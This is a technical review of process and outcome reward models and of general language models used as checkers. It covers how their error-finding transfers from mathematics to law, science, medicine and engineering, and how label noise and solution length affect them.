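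*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to get around the shortage of subject knowledge by training a checker on the links between steps. It reads only the question, the previous step and the current one, whereas an ordinary PRM reads every step so far, and it judges whether the current step follows logically from the previous one. GPT-4o-mini relabelled VersaPRM's training solutions for this purpose and found errors in a quarter of those previously labelled error-free.

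In the nine MMLU-Pro subjects furthest from mathematics, which include law, history and biology, the new checker, ContextPRM, improved on the plain vote by 6.5 points. The paper reports gains of 2.2 points for VersaPRM and about 0.5 for the maths-trained PRMs in the same subjects. Zeng and colleagues report 3.31 for VersaPRM with 16 solutions per question, so VersaPRM's disadvantage may be smaller than the newer paper suggests. In mathematics, ContextPRM scored 2.2 points below VersaPRM, though still well above the maths-trained model that both started from.

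The two parts of the method work much better together than separately. Compared with VersaPRM, the new labels alone added 0.84 points in the nine subjects, the narrower reading alone added 1.07, and the two together added 4.3.

The paper also reports results for separate checkers, each trained on one subject and tested on all of them. This comes closer to showing how well a checker works in an unfamiliar subject. The table gives the average gain over the plain vote for the training subjects the paper discusses.

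| Only training subject | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Psychology | 3.6 |
| Philosophy | 3.4 |
| Health | 2.9 |
| Physics | 1.7 |
| History | 1.2 |

Three of these checkers beat the 2.7 points that the paper reports for VersaPRM, which had trained on every subject. According to *ContextPRM*, checkers learn logic from psychology, philosophy and health, but mostly facts from physics and history. Grouping physics with history and health with philosophy is odd, and seems chosen to fit the results. The paper's other explanation, which is more convincing for physics, is that the starting model had already seen a lot of mathematics, so it had less to learn from physics solutions than from psychology solutions.

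The checker also probably learned more than logic. The new labels, like the old ones, mark a step as bad if it contains a factual or arithmetical mistake. In one of the paper's successful examples, a solution gives biotin as the vitamin needed to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation, when the right answer is riboflavin. ContextPRM gave that step a score of 0.01, while VersaPRM gave it 0.98. A reader could not find the mistake from the question or the previous step alone, so ContextPRM's low score must reflect either some knowledge of biochemistry or luck.

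Checkers can also miss an error when spotting it requires knowledge of the subject. In one law question, three friends fight with a sports fan, and one of them hits him with a bottle, but he cannot tell which. One solution begins with the claim that he cannot win damages from the man who started the fight because he cannot prove who swung the bottle. This seems reasonable to someone who does not know the rule, but it is wrong because a court can hold all three responsible if they acted together. ContextPRM still gave the step a high score of 0.88, and VersaPRM gave it 0.91.

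A checker that reads only one earlier step may also miss errors in longer work. If an engineer writes on page 1 that a beam's ends rotate freely and on page 4 uses the formula for fixed ends, a checker given only the end of page 3 along with that formula cannot detect the contradiction. MMLU-Pro solutions are short enough that this rarely matters.

Training can also carry over between subjects other than mathematics. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small checker to decide whether answers to science questions met the points on a marking checklist. The checker was then tested on medical answers, without having seen any medical labels. It reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for points met and points missed) of 0.718, though a checker trained on medicine did better.

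### Puzzles as training material

Researchers trained checkers on one kind of reasoning and tested them on another before process reward models (PRMs) became common. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 solutions to five kinds of simple puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or matching brackets, for *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They trained a small model to find the first error in solutions to four kinds of puzzle and tested it on the fifth. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

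| Puzzle left out of training | Small trained model | Larger model, prompted with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.33 | 11.67 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 37.67 | 18.00 |
| Logical deduction | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 26.00 | 22.00 |
| Matching brackets | 33.57 | 10.98 |

The small model did better than a different model on four of the five puzzles. Tyen and colleagues did not compare it with itself before training, so we can't be certain that the training caused the gain. The small model was also far from useful. They estimated that a checker must be right 60% to 70% of the time for acting on its verdicts to do more good than harm.

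These results are now mostly of historical interest. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) gave the same puzzles to reasoning models and concluded that these models were beginning to find the errors that older models had missed.

Puzzles remain attractive for training because a program can label them with certainty. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a chain of true-or-false deductions that a logic program has verified, and plant an error in one step, so the position of the first error is known exactly. For example, if exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false, the sound chain concludes that the second is true, while the flawed chain concludes that it is false. The program then recalculates the later steps so that they follow from the error, and a language model rewrites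 everything in ordinary English.

Chi and Wang reversed the usual direction of transfer by training Llama-3.1-8B on such puzzles and testing it on ProcessBench. Its average F1 rose from 4.1 without the training to 10.0 after 5,000 puzzles and 19.2 after 20,000. The smaller set helped with grade-school problems (3.8 to 18.0) but not with OlympiadBench (5.3 to 4.1). The larger set raised the OlympiadBench score to 18.6.

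The training clearly transfers, but scores remain low, with even Math-Shepherd averaging only 31.5. Some of the improvement may also come from the model no longer rejecting almost every solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces earlier results in which a prompted Llama-3.1-8B correctly located the error in 41.9% of flawed MATH solutions but accepted only 2.7% of correct ones. Such a model can raise its F1 substantially just by learning to accept some solutions. Chi and Wang report only the combined score, so we can't tell how much better their model became at finding mathematical errors.

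Checkers trained on mathematics did almost as well on logic as one trained on logic puzzles when Chi and Wang had several checkers choose the best of eight solutions on seven tests of logical reasoning. Plain Qwen-2.5-7B chose a right answer 56.7% of the time on average, two related models trained to check mathematics 61.0% and 60.1%, and the checker trained on logic puzzles 61.5%. The two related models differ from plain Qwen in more than their training as checkers, so some of their gain may have other causes. Most of these tests state everything the solver needs, as contest problems do, which may be why training on mathematics carries over to them better than to law.

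Two other projects add formal problems to a checker's training. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used planning puzzles, such as moving stacked blocks into a target arrangement. A planning program scores each move by whether it is impossible, leads to a dead end, wastes time or belongs to a shortest solution. Adding about a million such moves to the standard mathematics labels improved PRMs in mathematics and, by a larger margin, outside it. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) took its labels from formal logic and theorem proving, and its PRMs beat the ones they started from on average over 12 tests in ordinary language. Adding puzzles to a checker's training on contest mathematics may therefore help more than adding further contest problems. Puzzles are easy to label, and none of the labels are wrong.

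### Finding the first error outside mathematics

An engineer or a lecturer wants a checker to show where a piece of work goes wrong, and choosing among solutions is only a substitute for that. Sun and colleagues built a test of finding the first error in a solution, with 3,595 human-labelled solutions in four sciences and five types of logical reasoning. They tried 13 PRMs, all but two of them trained only on mathematics, and found that checkers that did well on ProcessBench did much worse on this test. The PRMs mostly failed by overlooking errors, whereas general models tended to report errors that were not there.

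A badly chosen threshold could produce the same failure. Sun and colleagues guarded against this for the PRMs that give only scores by choosing a new threshold for each subject from 40 labelled solutions. They used the other PRMs' verdicts without adjustment.

Length is harder to rule out. The solutions average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, so a checker has about twice as many chances to make a mistake. Deductive logic has the longest solutions, at 21.1 steps. This may be why Sun and colleagues report poor transfer to logic when a checker must identify one step out of about twenty, while Chi and Wang found that maths-trained checkers did well at picking the best of eight logic solutions.

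Jia and colleagues give a more recent figure for a checker trained on the subjects in question. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on VersaPRM's labelled solutions and tested it on 8,360 held-out solutions. Its F1 on the first-error task was 49.45. A second version, trained only on whether each solution contained an error and not where, scored 46.01. The same model trained by that second method on human-labelled mathematics averages 64.31 on ProcessBench, so the score is 18 points lower than in mathematics even with training in the right subjects.

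Some of the shortfall must come from the labels, because about a quarter of them are wrong and even a perfect checker would lose marks for disagreeing with those. But wrong labels cannot explain the checker's main weakness, which is that it rejects too many sound solutions. The version trained on step labels identified the faulty step in 77% of the flawed solutions but passed only 36% of those labelled sound. Zeng and colleagues checked by hand and found that around 17% of the solutions labelled sound contain an error. Even if the checker had caught all of these, it would still have raised a false alarm on more than half of the truly sound solutions. An engineering office using such a checker would have to reread most of its correct calculations.

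## Why step-by-step checking weakens on long and noisily labelled solutions

Process reward models (PRMs) trained on mathematics help less in other subjects. Unfamiliar subject matter may be one reason, but solutions in other subjects can also be much longer, and their step labels usually come from a language model instead of a person. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) tested whether scoring every step is still worthwhile under those conditions by comparing PRMs with outcome reward models (ORMs), which give one score to a whole solution.

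### Four kinds of trained checker

Lee and colleagues trained two versions of each. The discriminative version outputs a score directly. The generative version writes an assessment of the solution, then a verdict. Its score is the probability it assigns to a favourable verdict, averaged over 10 or 16 assessments.

The generative ORM also works through the solution step by step, as prompted, but gives a verdict only at the end. The generative PRM gives a verdict on each step and stops at the first step it marks wrong. Suppose the engineer in the beam example divides by 12, then checks the drawing and changes the divisor to 8. A generative ORM could flag the 12, continue to the correction, and pass the calculation, whereas a generative PRM would stop at the 12.

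In mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained small reasoning models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) on human step labels to check solutions. As in earlier work, the discriminative process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, beat the discriminative outcome reward model (ORM), which scores the solution as a whole. The generative versions of both were better still at choosing the best of 16 solutions, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

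The researchers then trained all four kinds of checker on VersaPRM's automatically labelled solutions from 14 subjects, starting each from the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from early 2025. Each checker picked one solution out of 16, and the table shows how often its pick had the right answer.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Plain vote (%) | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
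|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The discriminative PRM no longer has an advantage, and the generative ORM leads every row by two to five points. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which fits the first three rows, but in the last two it beats both discriminative checkers.

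The generative ORM was also the best overall in mathematics, so someone who chose a checker by its mathematics results would have chosen well. However, it took over 100 times as long per solution as the discriminative checkers.

The two experiments differ in more than subject. People labelled the mathematics steps, whereas a language model labelled the others, about three-quarters of them correctly. The change in ranking therefore doesn't show that a PRM's skill depends on the subject. Lee and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the length of the solutions and the quality of the labels.

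### How false alarms add up

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and rejects any solution with a flagged step. If its errors are independent, it accepts a correct solution of n steps with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is about 90% for 5 steps and 45% for 40.

False alarms also make real errors harder to find. If the first error is in step 30, the checker has only a 56% chance of reaching it without a false alarm. To pass 90% of correct 40-step solutions, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.26%, and adjusting its threshold to do that would make it miss more real errors.

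The independence assumption matters because false alarms may cluster in certain solutions. A checker might raise false alarms on 4% of sound steps in half of all solutions, perhaps those with unusual notation, and on none in the other half. Its average rate is still 2%, but it passes 60% of sound 40-step solutions, more than independence would predict. A checker that is stricter on later steps would reject more long solutions than its false-alarm rate on early steps suggests.

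*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) found signs of both effects when a small general model rated nearly 600,000 steps of mathematics solutions that people had already labelled. The paper calls the model GPT-5-mini, although its settings list GPT-5.4 mini.

| Part of the solution | Steps that people rated sound (%) | Steps that the model passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 89.7 | 92.4 |
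| Second fifth | 92.3 | 88.3 |
| Third fifth | 92.3 | 82.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 91.2 | 74.1 |
| Last fifth | 92.1 | 59.9 |

The model rejects more steps towards the end of a solution, although the steps get no worse. In the last fifth, it must have rejected at least 35% of the sound steps. Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest that the model's uncertainty accumulates, that it confuses the soundness of a step with the correctness of the answer, and that later steps are longer and more complex. Results for steps from the same problem were also correlated, and allowing for this roughly tripled the margins of error in the team's estimates.

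Telling the model how strict it was halved its false alarms but made it only slightly better at distinguishing good steps from bad ones. On an equal mix of the two, its accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.3%. Some of that weakness may come from the labels, because the researchers counted steps as unsound when annotators had rated them neutral.

False alarms do less damage in best-of-N selection, where they matter only if they change which solution ranks first. Candidates of equal length are equally likely to trigger them. When lengths differ, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step favours shorter ones, since every extra step is another chance of a low score.

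### What the theorems assume

Lee and colleagues also prove that when a PRM multiplies its step scores together, its error grows with the length of the solution. If each score is typically off by 5% in a random direction, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by about 12% after 5 steps and 37% after 40. Formally, the expected squared error of the product's logarithm grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. This minimum is higher for a generative PRM, because the random wording of each assessment adds error. An ORM's error stays below a limit that does not depend on length.

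These results rest on four main assumptions.

- If the final step is correct, every earlier step is correct too.
- A PRM's step scores contain, on average, at least a certain amount of random error.
- Errors in distant steps are unrelated, and errors in neighbouring steps do not cancel out enough to stop the growth.
- The random error in an ORM's score has a limit that does not depend on length.

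The last assumption is close to the conclusion itself. An ORM might well make more mistakes reading 40 steps than reading 5, and the proof contains no argument that it wouldn't. The first assumption rules out solutions that recover from an error, although Lee and colleagues use such solutions to explain why PRMs fail. The proof also uses the product of the step scores, whereas their discriminative PRMs used the lowest step score in the experiments. That mismatch is less serious, because the two rules gave accuracies within half a point of each other.

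The experiments give better evidence than the theorems. When the checkers had to judge whether each solution's answer was right, both PRMs fell further behind the ORMs as solutions got longer. Lee and colleagues also correlated the average number of steps with each checker's gain over a plain vote across the 14 subjects. The correlation was −0.608 for the generative PRM, −0.058 for the discriminative PRM, 0.316 for the discriminative ORM and 0.399 for the generative ORM. With only 14 subjects, a correlation between about −0.53 and 0.53 could easily be chance, so only the generative PRM's is convincing. Long solutions may hurt discriminative PRMs too, but their gains across subjects don't show it.

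### When a solution recovers from an error

Most PRM training data stops at the first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong. In ProcessBench, 521 solutions (15.3%) contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. The PRMs that Lee and colleagues trained were particularly bad at predicting that these answers were right, and the larger PRMs did worse than the smaller ones. The ORMs did better, and improved with size.

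This comparison favours lenient checkers, because all these solutions have right answers and a checker that passed everything would get full marks. The ORMs can't have learned in training to accept solutions with repaired errors, because in mathematics Lee and colleagues labelled a solution as good only if every step was right. The ORMs may have missed some of the errors. But their scores did depend on the intermediate steps, and dropped when the researchers replaced those steps with ones from other solutions.

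Not all the solutions in that 15.3% repaired their errors, either. Zheng and colleagues labelled only the first error, so the data don't show how many did. Two versions of the beam calculation show why this matters. In one, the engineer divides by 12, notices that the ends can rotate, divides by 8 instead and gets 45 kilonewton-metres. In the other, the engineer divides by 12 but also misreads the load as 15 kilonewtons per metre, and gets 45 as well. If the firm wants to know whether it can rely on the result, it would be wrong to reject the first calculation but right to reject the second, because the second contains two errors that happen to cancel out. If someone later corrects the load, the moment will drop to 30.

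The purpose of the check matters too. A reviewer might reasonably flag the abandoned line in the first calculation so nobody copies it, but should not treat it as a reason to redesign the beam.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested PRMs on solutions that contained an error and then corrected it. Math-Shepherd passed 79% of error-free solutions but only 27% of self-corrected ones. The figures were 93% and 59% for a Skywork PRM, and 98% and 88% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Self-corrected solutions are probably longer, so ordinary false alarms may explain part of the difference.

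Yang and colleagues then labelled training data so that a step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach. A PRM trained on these labels reached an ordinary F1 of 0.83 on individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the best of the others. It scores a solution by its last step, so a solution that recovers from an error can still score well. Lee and colleagues also tried scoring by the last step, but it worked slightly worse than using the lowest-scoring step. One likely reason is that their PRMs' training data included no steps after the first error.

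An early error is still a good reason to doubt the rest of a solution. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a mistake in the first step disproportionately damaged what followed, even in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models that reason at length. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), training on examples with more reflection improved models' first answers but did not teach them to correct errors.

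### Labels that depend on what happens next

Automatic labelling usually marks a step as good if a model can get from it to the right answer. When a model recovers from an error, this therefore corrupts the labels as well as the tests. The step with the wrong divisor gets a good label if the model corrects the divisor later. A sound step can also get a bad label if the model makes a new mistake after it.

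*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with human ones and found that they matched only 61% to 67% of the time. Using a bigger model did not help, since a 32-billion-parameter model matched the human labels 63% of the time and a 1.5-billion-parameter model 67%. Long solutions make the problem worse. When Yang and colleagues had two models label the same solutions, the labels agreed on 79% of steps overall and on a smaller share of steps in longer solutions.

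*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) measured how the source of its labels affects a small PRM.

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | First-error F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| A language model reading each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Whether a model can reach the right answer | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

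Human labels were clearly best for finding errors, even with less than a third as many examples. In best-of-8 the order was reversed, but the differences were small and a plain vote (66.2%) beat all three. Zhang and colleagues found that many PRMs gave their lowest score to the final answer step, so they were partly judging the answer rather than the reasoning.

Lee and colleagues compared checkers largely by how well they choose among solutions, so their results are little evidence of which kind is best at locating an error. A discriminative ORM does not locate errors. A generative ORM may mention the faulty step in its assessment, but Lee and colleagues did not grade the assessments.

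In a test of label noise, randomly flipping more of the human step labels made the discriminative PRM much worse on grade-school problems but affected the generative PRM less. The ORMs in the 14-subject experiment were not exposed to noisy step labels because their labels came from the answer key.

Noisy labels can still be useful if the training allows for them. Xie and colleagues discarded evidence from solutions that explicitly went back and corrected the step in question, which raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. They then let the PRM revise labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions, which raised the average to 57.4. Jia and colleagues report that their method, which learns step scores from outcome labels alone, had the highest average of the checkers they compared at choosing solutions to school competition problems. Both results are for mathematics only.

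### Filtering that removes long examples

To train the generative checkers, Lee and colleagues had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from March 2025, write assessments of the training solutions. They kept only the assessments that matched the labels, a procedure called consensus filtering. An assessment for the ORM had to match only the label for whether the answer was right, while one for the PRM had to match the label of every step up to the first error.

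Assessments of long solutions rarely survive the second test. If QwQ-32B and the labels had a 95% chance of agreeing on each step, independently of the others, 77% of assessments of sound 5-step solutions would survive, but only 13% of assessments of sound 40-step solutions would. In practice, 51% of the assessments survived for the ORM and 28% for the PRM. In engineering, 37% survived for the ORM and 13.5% for the PRM.

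The generative PRM therefore trained on shorter solutions than those in the test. Lee and colleagues measured this gap with the Wasserstein distance, here roughly the average number of steps by which the training lengths would have to change to match the test lengths. The distance was 0.2 before filtering. Filtering raised it to 0.5 for the ORM and 3.1 for the PRM. In engineering, the PRM's distance was 12.7.

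The generative PRM gained less over a plain vote in subjects where this distance was larger (a correlation of −0.625). The correlations for the other checkers were weak, between 0.05 and 0.35. The subjects that lost the most long examples probably also have the longest test solutions, so this correlation can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of length.

A follow-up experiment suggests that filtering explains only part of the problem. Lee and colleagues relaxed the rule so that 45.5% of the assessments passed and the distance fell from 3.1 to 2.0, but the PRM's best-of-16 accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. The relaxed rule kept few additional engineering assessments, so the experiment doesn't show how a full set of long engineering examples would affect accuracy.

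Filtering the training data can also help. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where two automatic labelling methods agreed on the position of the first error. Training on the remaining 40% of the data produced a much better PRM than training on the full set with labels based on reaching the right answer. A firm that filters its own examples should compare their lengths before and after filtering, because better results on short calculations could hide worse results on long ones.

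### Training on a single subject

Lee and colleagues also trained separate checkers on each of the 14 subjects and tested each checker on the subject it was trained on. Both discriminative checkers were much less accurate than when trained on all 14 subjects, and the ORM lost slightly more accuracy than the PRM. The two generative checkers lost little accuracy and sometimes improved.

The single-subject checkers had less variety and far less data. History had 81 training questions and computer science 110, out of 5,750 in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether the discriminative checkers needed other subjects or just more examples. Either way, a generative checker is the safer choice for an engineering office with a few hundred labelled calculations.

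### Larger and newer checkers

All these comparisons involve small checkers. Lee and colleagues trained small adapters on models of at most 14 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning. They did not try reinforcement learning, give the checkers tools, or test frontier models. No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

In some results, larger models do better when they judge every step. On Hard2Verify's first-error task, this helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not o4-mini. These models can reconsider a step before giving a verdict, which a small discriminative PRM can't do.

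Two papers from 2026 that seem to contradict Lee and colleagues tested different things. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that checking the process beats checking the outcome in mathematics and code, but its outcome checker uses only the final answer, whereas the ORMs in Lee and colleagues' study use the whole solution. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding individual steps while training a model to solve problems helped more on tests with longer solutions, with a correlation of 0.91. But even its longest solutions averaged only 3.6 steps, so false alarms had little chance to add up.

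Another option is to check a summary of a long solution instead of the full reasoning, as Wu and colleagues trained a model to do. Their checker scored 83.1 on their own test, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. A summary can leave out abandoned attempts, which removes many of the steps that might cause a false alarm. An engineering office could use this approach only if the summary became the official calculation, because errors in the full version would otherwise go unchecked.

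## How general models rank as checkers from one subject to another

An engineering office that wants a checker will probably prompt a general language model instead of training a small one. Most comparisons of how well these models check work use mathematics, so the office needs to know whether the model that checks mathematics best is also the best in other subjects. A fair test would give the same models the same checking task in several subjects, without an answer key.

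Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *FindTheFlaws*. They gave sound and flawed solutions from several fields to eight general models released between late 2024 and mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Each model had to identify whether a solution was sound and, if not, what was wrong with it.

### Medicine, science, code, law and Lojban

The material comes from five collections, which differ in where the errors come from.

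- Adversarial MedQA has solutions to medical exam questions. A language model made the errors naturally, and clinicians annotated them.
- GPQA Diamond Plus has graduate-level science questions. Experts wrote the flawed solutions.
- Modified TheoremQA is the mathematics set. Language models wrote both the sound and the flawed solutions.
- Python650 has programming problems, proposed programs, and arguments by language models about whether each program works.
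- CELS covers law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a grammar based on formal logic. Experts labelled every sentence of the model-written solutions, and the checker also judges sentence by sentence.

The table gives the best score any model got on each test. Verdicts are scored by ordinary F1, with sound work as the positive class. A checker that called every item sound would also get a fairly high F1 on some tests, so the third column of figures gives that score, calculated from the share of sound items in each set.

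| Test | Verdict F1: best model | Verdict F1: human baseline | Verdict F1: passing everything | Names the error: best model (%) | Names the error: baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 0.937 | 0.548 | 0.44 | 80.4 | 34.4 |
| Science (GPQA) | 0.799 | – | 0.67 | 69.1 | 78.5 (o3) |
| Mathematics (TheoremQA) | 0.872 | – | 0.67 | 87.4 | 90.5 (o3) |
| Python programs | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.67 | – | – |
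| Arguments about Python programs | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.51 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| Law | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.67 | 81.9 | 58.7 |
| Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.55 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.81 | 81.9 | 84.6 |

The verdict scores can't show whether a checker performs equally well across subjects, because the score for passing every sentence differs between them. The best model scored 0.937 in medicine and 0.936 in surgery, but a checker that passed every sentence would score 0.44 in medicine and 0.81 in surgery, where 69% of the sentences are sound. The best model therefore improved on that baseline far more in medicine.

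Accuracy at naming errors doesn't depend on the share of sound work. It ranges from 69.1% in science to 87.4% in mathematics. However, each row shows whichever model did best on that test, so an office that used one model for everything would do worse on some tests. The science errors may also be harder to find because experts wrote them, whereas language models wrote the mathematics errors.

The human baselines also differ between the two subjects. In medicine, a single clinician worked alone, and several clinicians supplied the correct labels. In surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians did about as well as the best models. The models' large lead in medicine may therefore reflect the advantage of a panel over one clinician as much as the advantage of AI, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that several clinicians together might have scored higher.

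### Saying that work is flawed and naming the flaw

GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, was about as good as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but worse than both at identifying the error. Comparing only the models' verdicts would have missed this difference.

A checker can solve the problem itself, compare answers, and reach the right verdict without understanding the mistake. It works well in *FindTheFlaws* because the errors are generally serious enough to make the conclusion wrong. This method is less useful to an engineer, who has to know what to change.

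In science and mathematics, Recchia and colleagues tried to measure how much worse a checker does without the correct solution. They showed o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the author's in 78.5% of the science cases, compared with 69.1% for the best model without the correct solution. In mathematics the figures were 90.5% and 87.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

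Lacking the right solution therefore doesn't explain most of the marks lost in science. Two people can disagree about which of two related steps is the first error. The grading may also be at fault, because a Claude Sonnet model judged whether two descriptions matched, and Claude models were among those tested. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) uses the same approach with students' mistakes.

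The lowest score in *FindTheFlaws*, 40.1%, comes from a harder version of the Python test. Recchia and colleagues selected 294 arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but misidentified its errors, and the checker had to say what was wrong with each argument. In the beam example, this would be like reviewing a note in which a colleague rejects the calculation because of the load, when the load is right and the divisor is wrong.

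Comparing answers doesn't help here, since the note's conclusion is correct. The human baseline was even lower, at 26.4%, and both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments with the right conclusion. Experts also agreed with one another so rarely that some of these cases may have no single right answer. (The printed margin of error for the 40.1% can't be right, because it runs from 74.1% to 86.7%. With 294 arguments, the margin should be about six points either way.)

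This result matters to anyone who plans to have one model check another model's review. The second model will probably detect a wrong verdict, but it is much less likely to detect a wrong reason for a right verdict. If it misses the wrong reason, the engineer will change the wrong line.

### Where the order changes

o3 clearly led the field in medicine, science and code. It was also the only model to match the human expert in Lojban. At the other end, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, was the weakest on several tests. Differences as large as the one between o3 and Llama seem to carry over between subjects.

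The middle of the ranking was less stable. Recchia and colleagues found that o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 swapped places between code and science when they had to name the error in a solution. In code, Claude Opus 4 beat the human baseline and o3-mini only matched it, so o3-mini must have been ahead in science. In law, the Claude models named errors well and o3-mini and GPT-4o did very poorly, but the law set contains only 40 solutions.

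Recchia and colleagues do not list mathematics among the tests that o3 clearly won, so an office that compared the models only on mathematics might not have picked o3, which led in medicine, science and code.

One earlier test, *MR-Ben* (2024), asked models to locate and explain errors in solutions written by language models, in subjects including mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, logic and coding. It has 5,975 questions, more than any of the sets in *FindTheFlaws*, but its first results, from June 2024, cover models older than any in the table above.

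*MPBench*, the test with images, gives scores by subject for three models from 2024. The table shows how well they judged the steps of a solution. Random scoring would get 29.6.

| Model | Science | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 thinking | 67.3 | 64.7 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4o | 63.1 | 66.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.0 | 31.3 | 29.2 |

Gemini leads in science and GPT-4o leads in mathematics. The paper doesn't report rank correlations, but these scores give a Spearman correlation of 0.5 between mathematics and science, and of 1 between mathematics and common sense. Neither figure means much with only three models, because random rankings would give a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time.

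GPT-4o also inserted the test's errors, which may have affected its own scores. The mathematics column is based on 322 items, compared with 2,248 for science.

Even within mathematics, the models' ranking depends on the task. When the models had to choose the best of several solutions, Gemini scored 72.7 and GPT-4o 68.6, although GPT-4o was better at judging steps. Qwen, which was no better than random at judging steps, scored 68.5. An office that compares models by how well they choose among finished solutions may therefore pick the wrong one for finding errors.

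### How far solving ability predicts checking ability

Far more tests measure how well models solve problems than how well they check solutions. If good solvers were reliably good checkers, an office could use the existing rankings of solvers to choose a checker for each subject.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then check one another's solutions. All but GPT-4o were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems covered mathematics, college-level knowledge, and reasoning in ordinary language. In each area, better solvers were generally better checkers.

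The correlation between solving ability and checking accuracy depended on how hard the problems were. It was above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and stronger solvers checked little better than weaker ones. In the other two areas, solving ability made almost no difference to checking accuracy on hard problems. Checkers that solved more than 90% of the easy problems still differed widely in how well they checked them.

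Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because checkers often work out their own answer for comparison. On a hard problem that answer is more likely to be wrong, so the checker rejects correct answers. Their results fit this explanation, since harder problems made the checkers worse at accepting correct answers but had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they caught.

Right and wrong here refer only to the final answer. A checker that rejected a right answer because the argument for it was flawed would lose marks, although an engineer might find the warning useful.

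A model may also be better at checking solutions to problems it can solve itself. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) tested this in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, using the first-error task on ProcessBench. GPT-5 correctly checked 70.5% of the solutions to school competition problems it had solved, but only 24.6% of the solutions to those it had failed to solve.

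The difference is large, but there are good reasons to distrust it. GPT-5 named the right step in only 7.4% of the flawed competition solutions, although it did well on the much harder Hard2Verify. The low score may come from how the steps are numbered. ProcessBench numbers them from 0, so a model that counts from 1 would be marked wrong on nearly every flawed solution. In one of the paper's own examples, GPT-4 quoted exactly the false statement that the annotators had marked, but called it step 3 when the label was step 2. GPT-5's solving score of 30.5% is also implausibly low and may reflect a problem with matching answers.

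Even without these faults, the comparison would be hard to interpret. GPT-5 correctly judged 87.4% of the error-free solutions and 7.4% of the flawed ones. If 79% of the problems it solved came with an error-free solution, and only 21% of the others did, that imbalance alone would produce the whole difference between 70.5% and 24.6%. Some imbalance is likely, because problems that are easy for GPT-5 are probably easy for other models too. Zhang, Fu and Jin do not separate the effect of solving a problem from the effect of being given an error-free solution.

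Models that solve problems about equally well can also differ widely in how well they check solutions. *MR-GSM8K* (2023) found that, in grade-school mathematics, some models came close to GPT-4 at solving problems but fell more than 20 points behind it at marking solutions.

### When catching errors is easier than solving

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the triangulated frameworks that hold up many roofs and bridges. The models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of the problems, but every model caught at least 90.4% of the errors that the researchers had planted in students' solutions.

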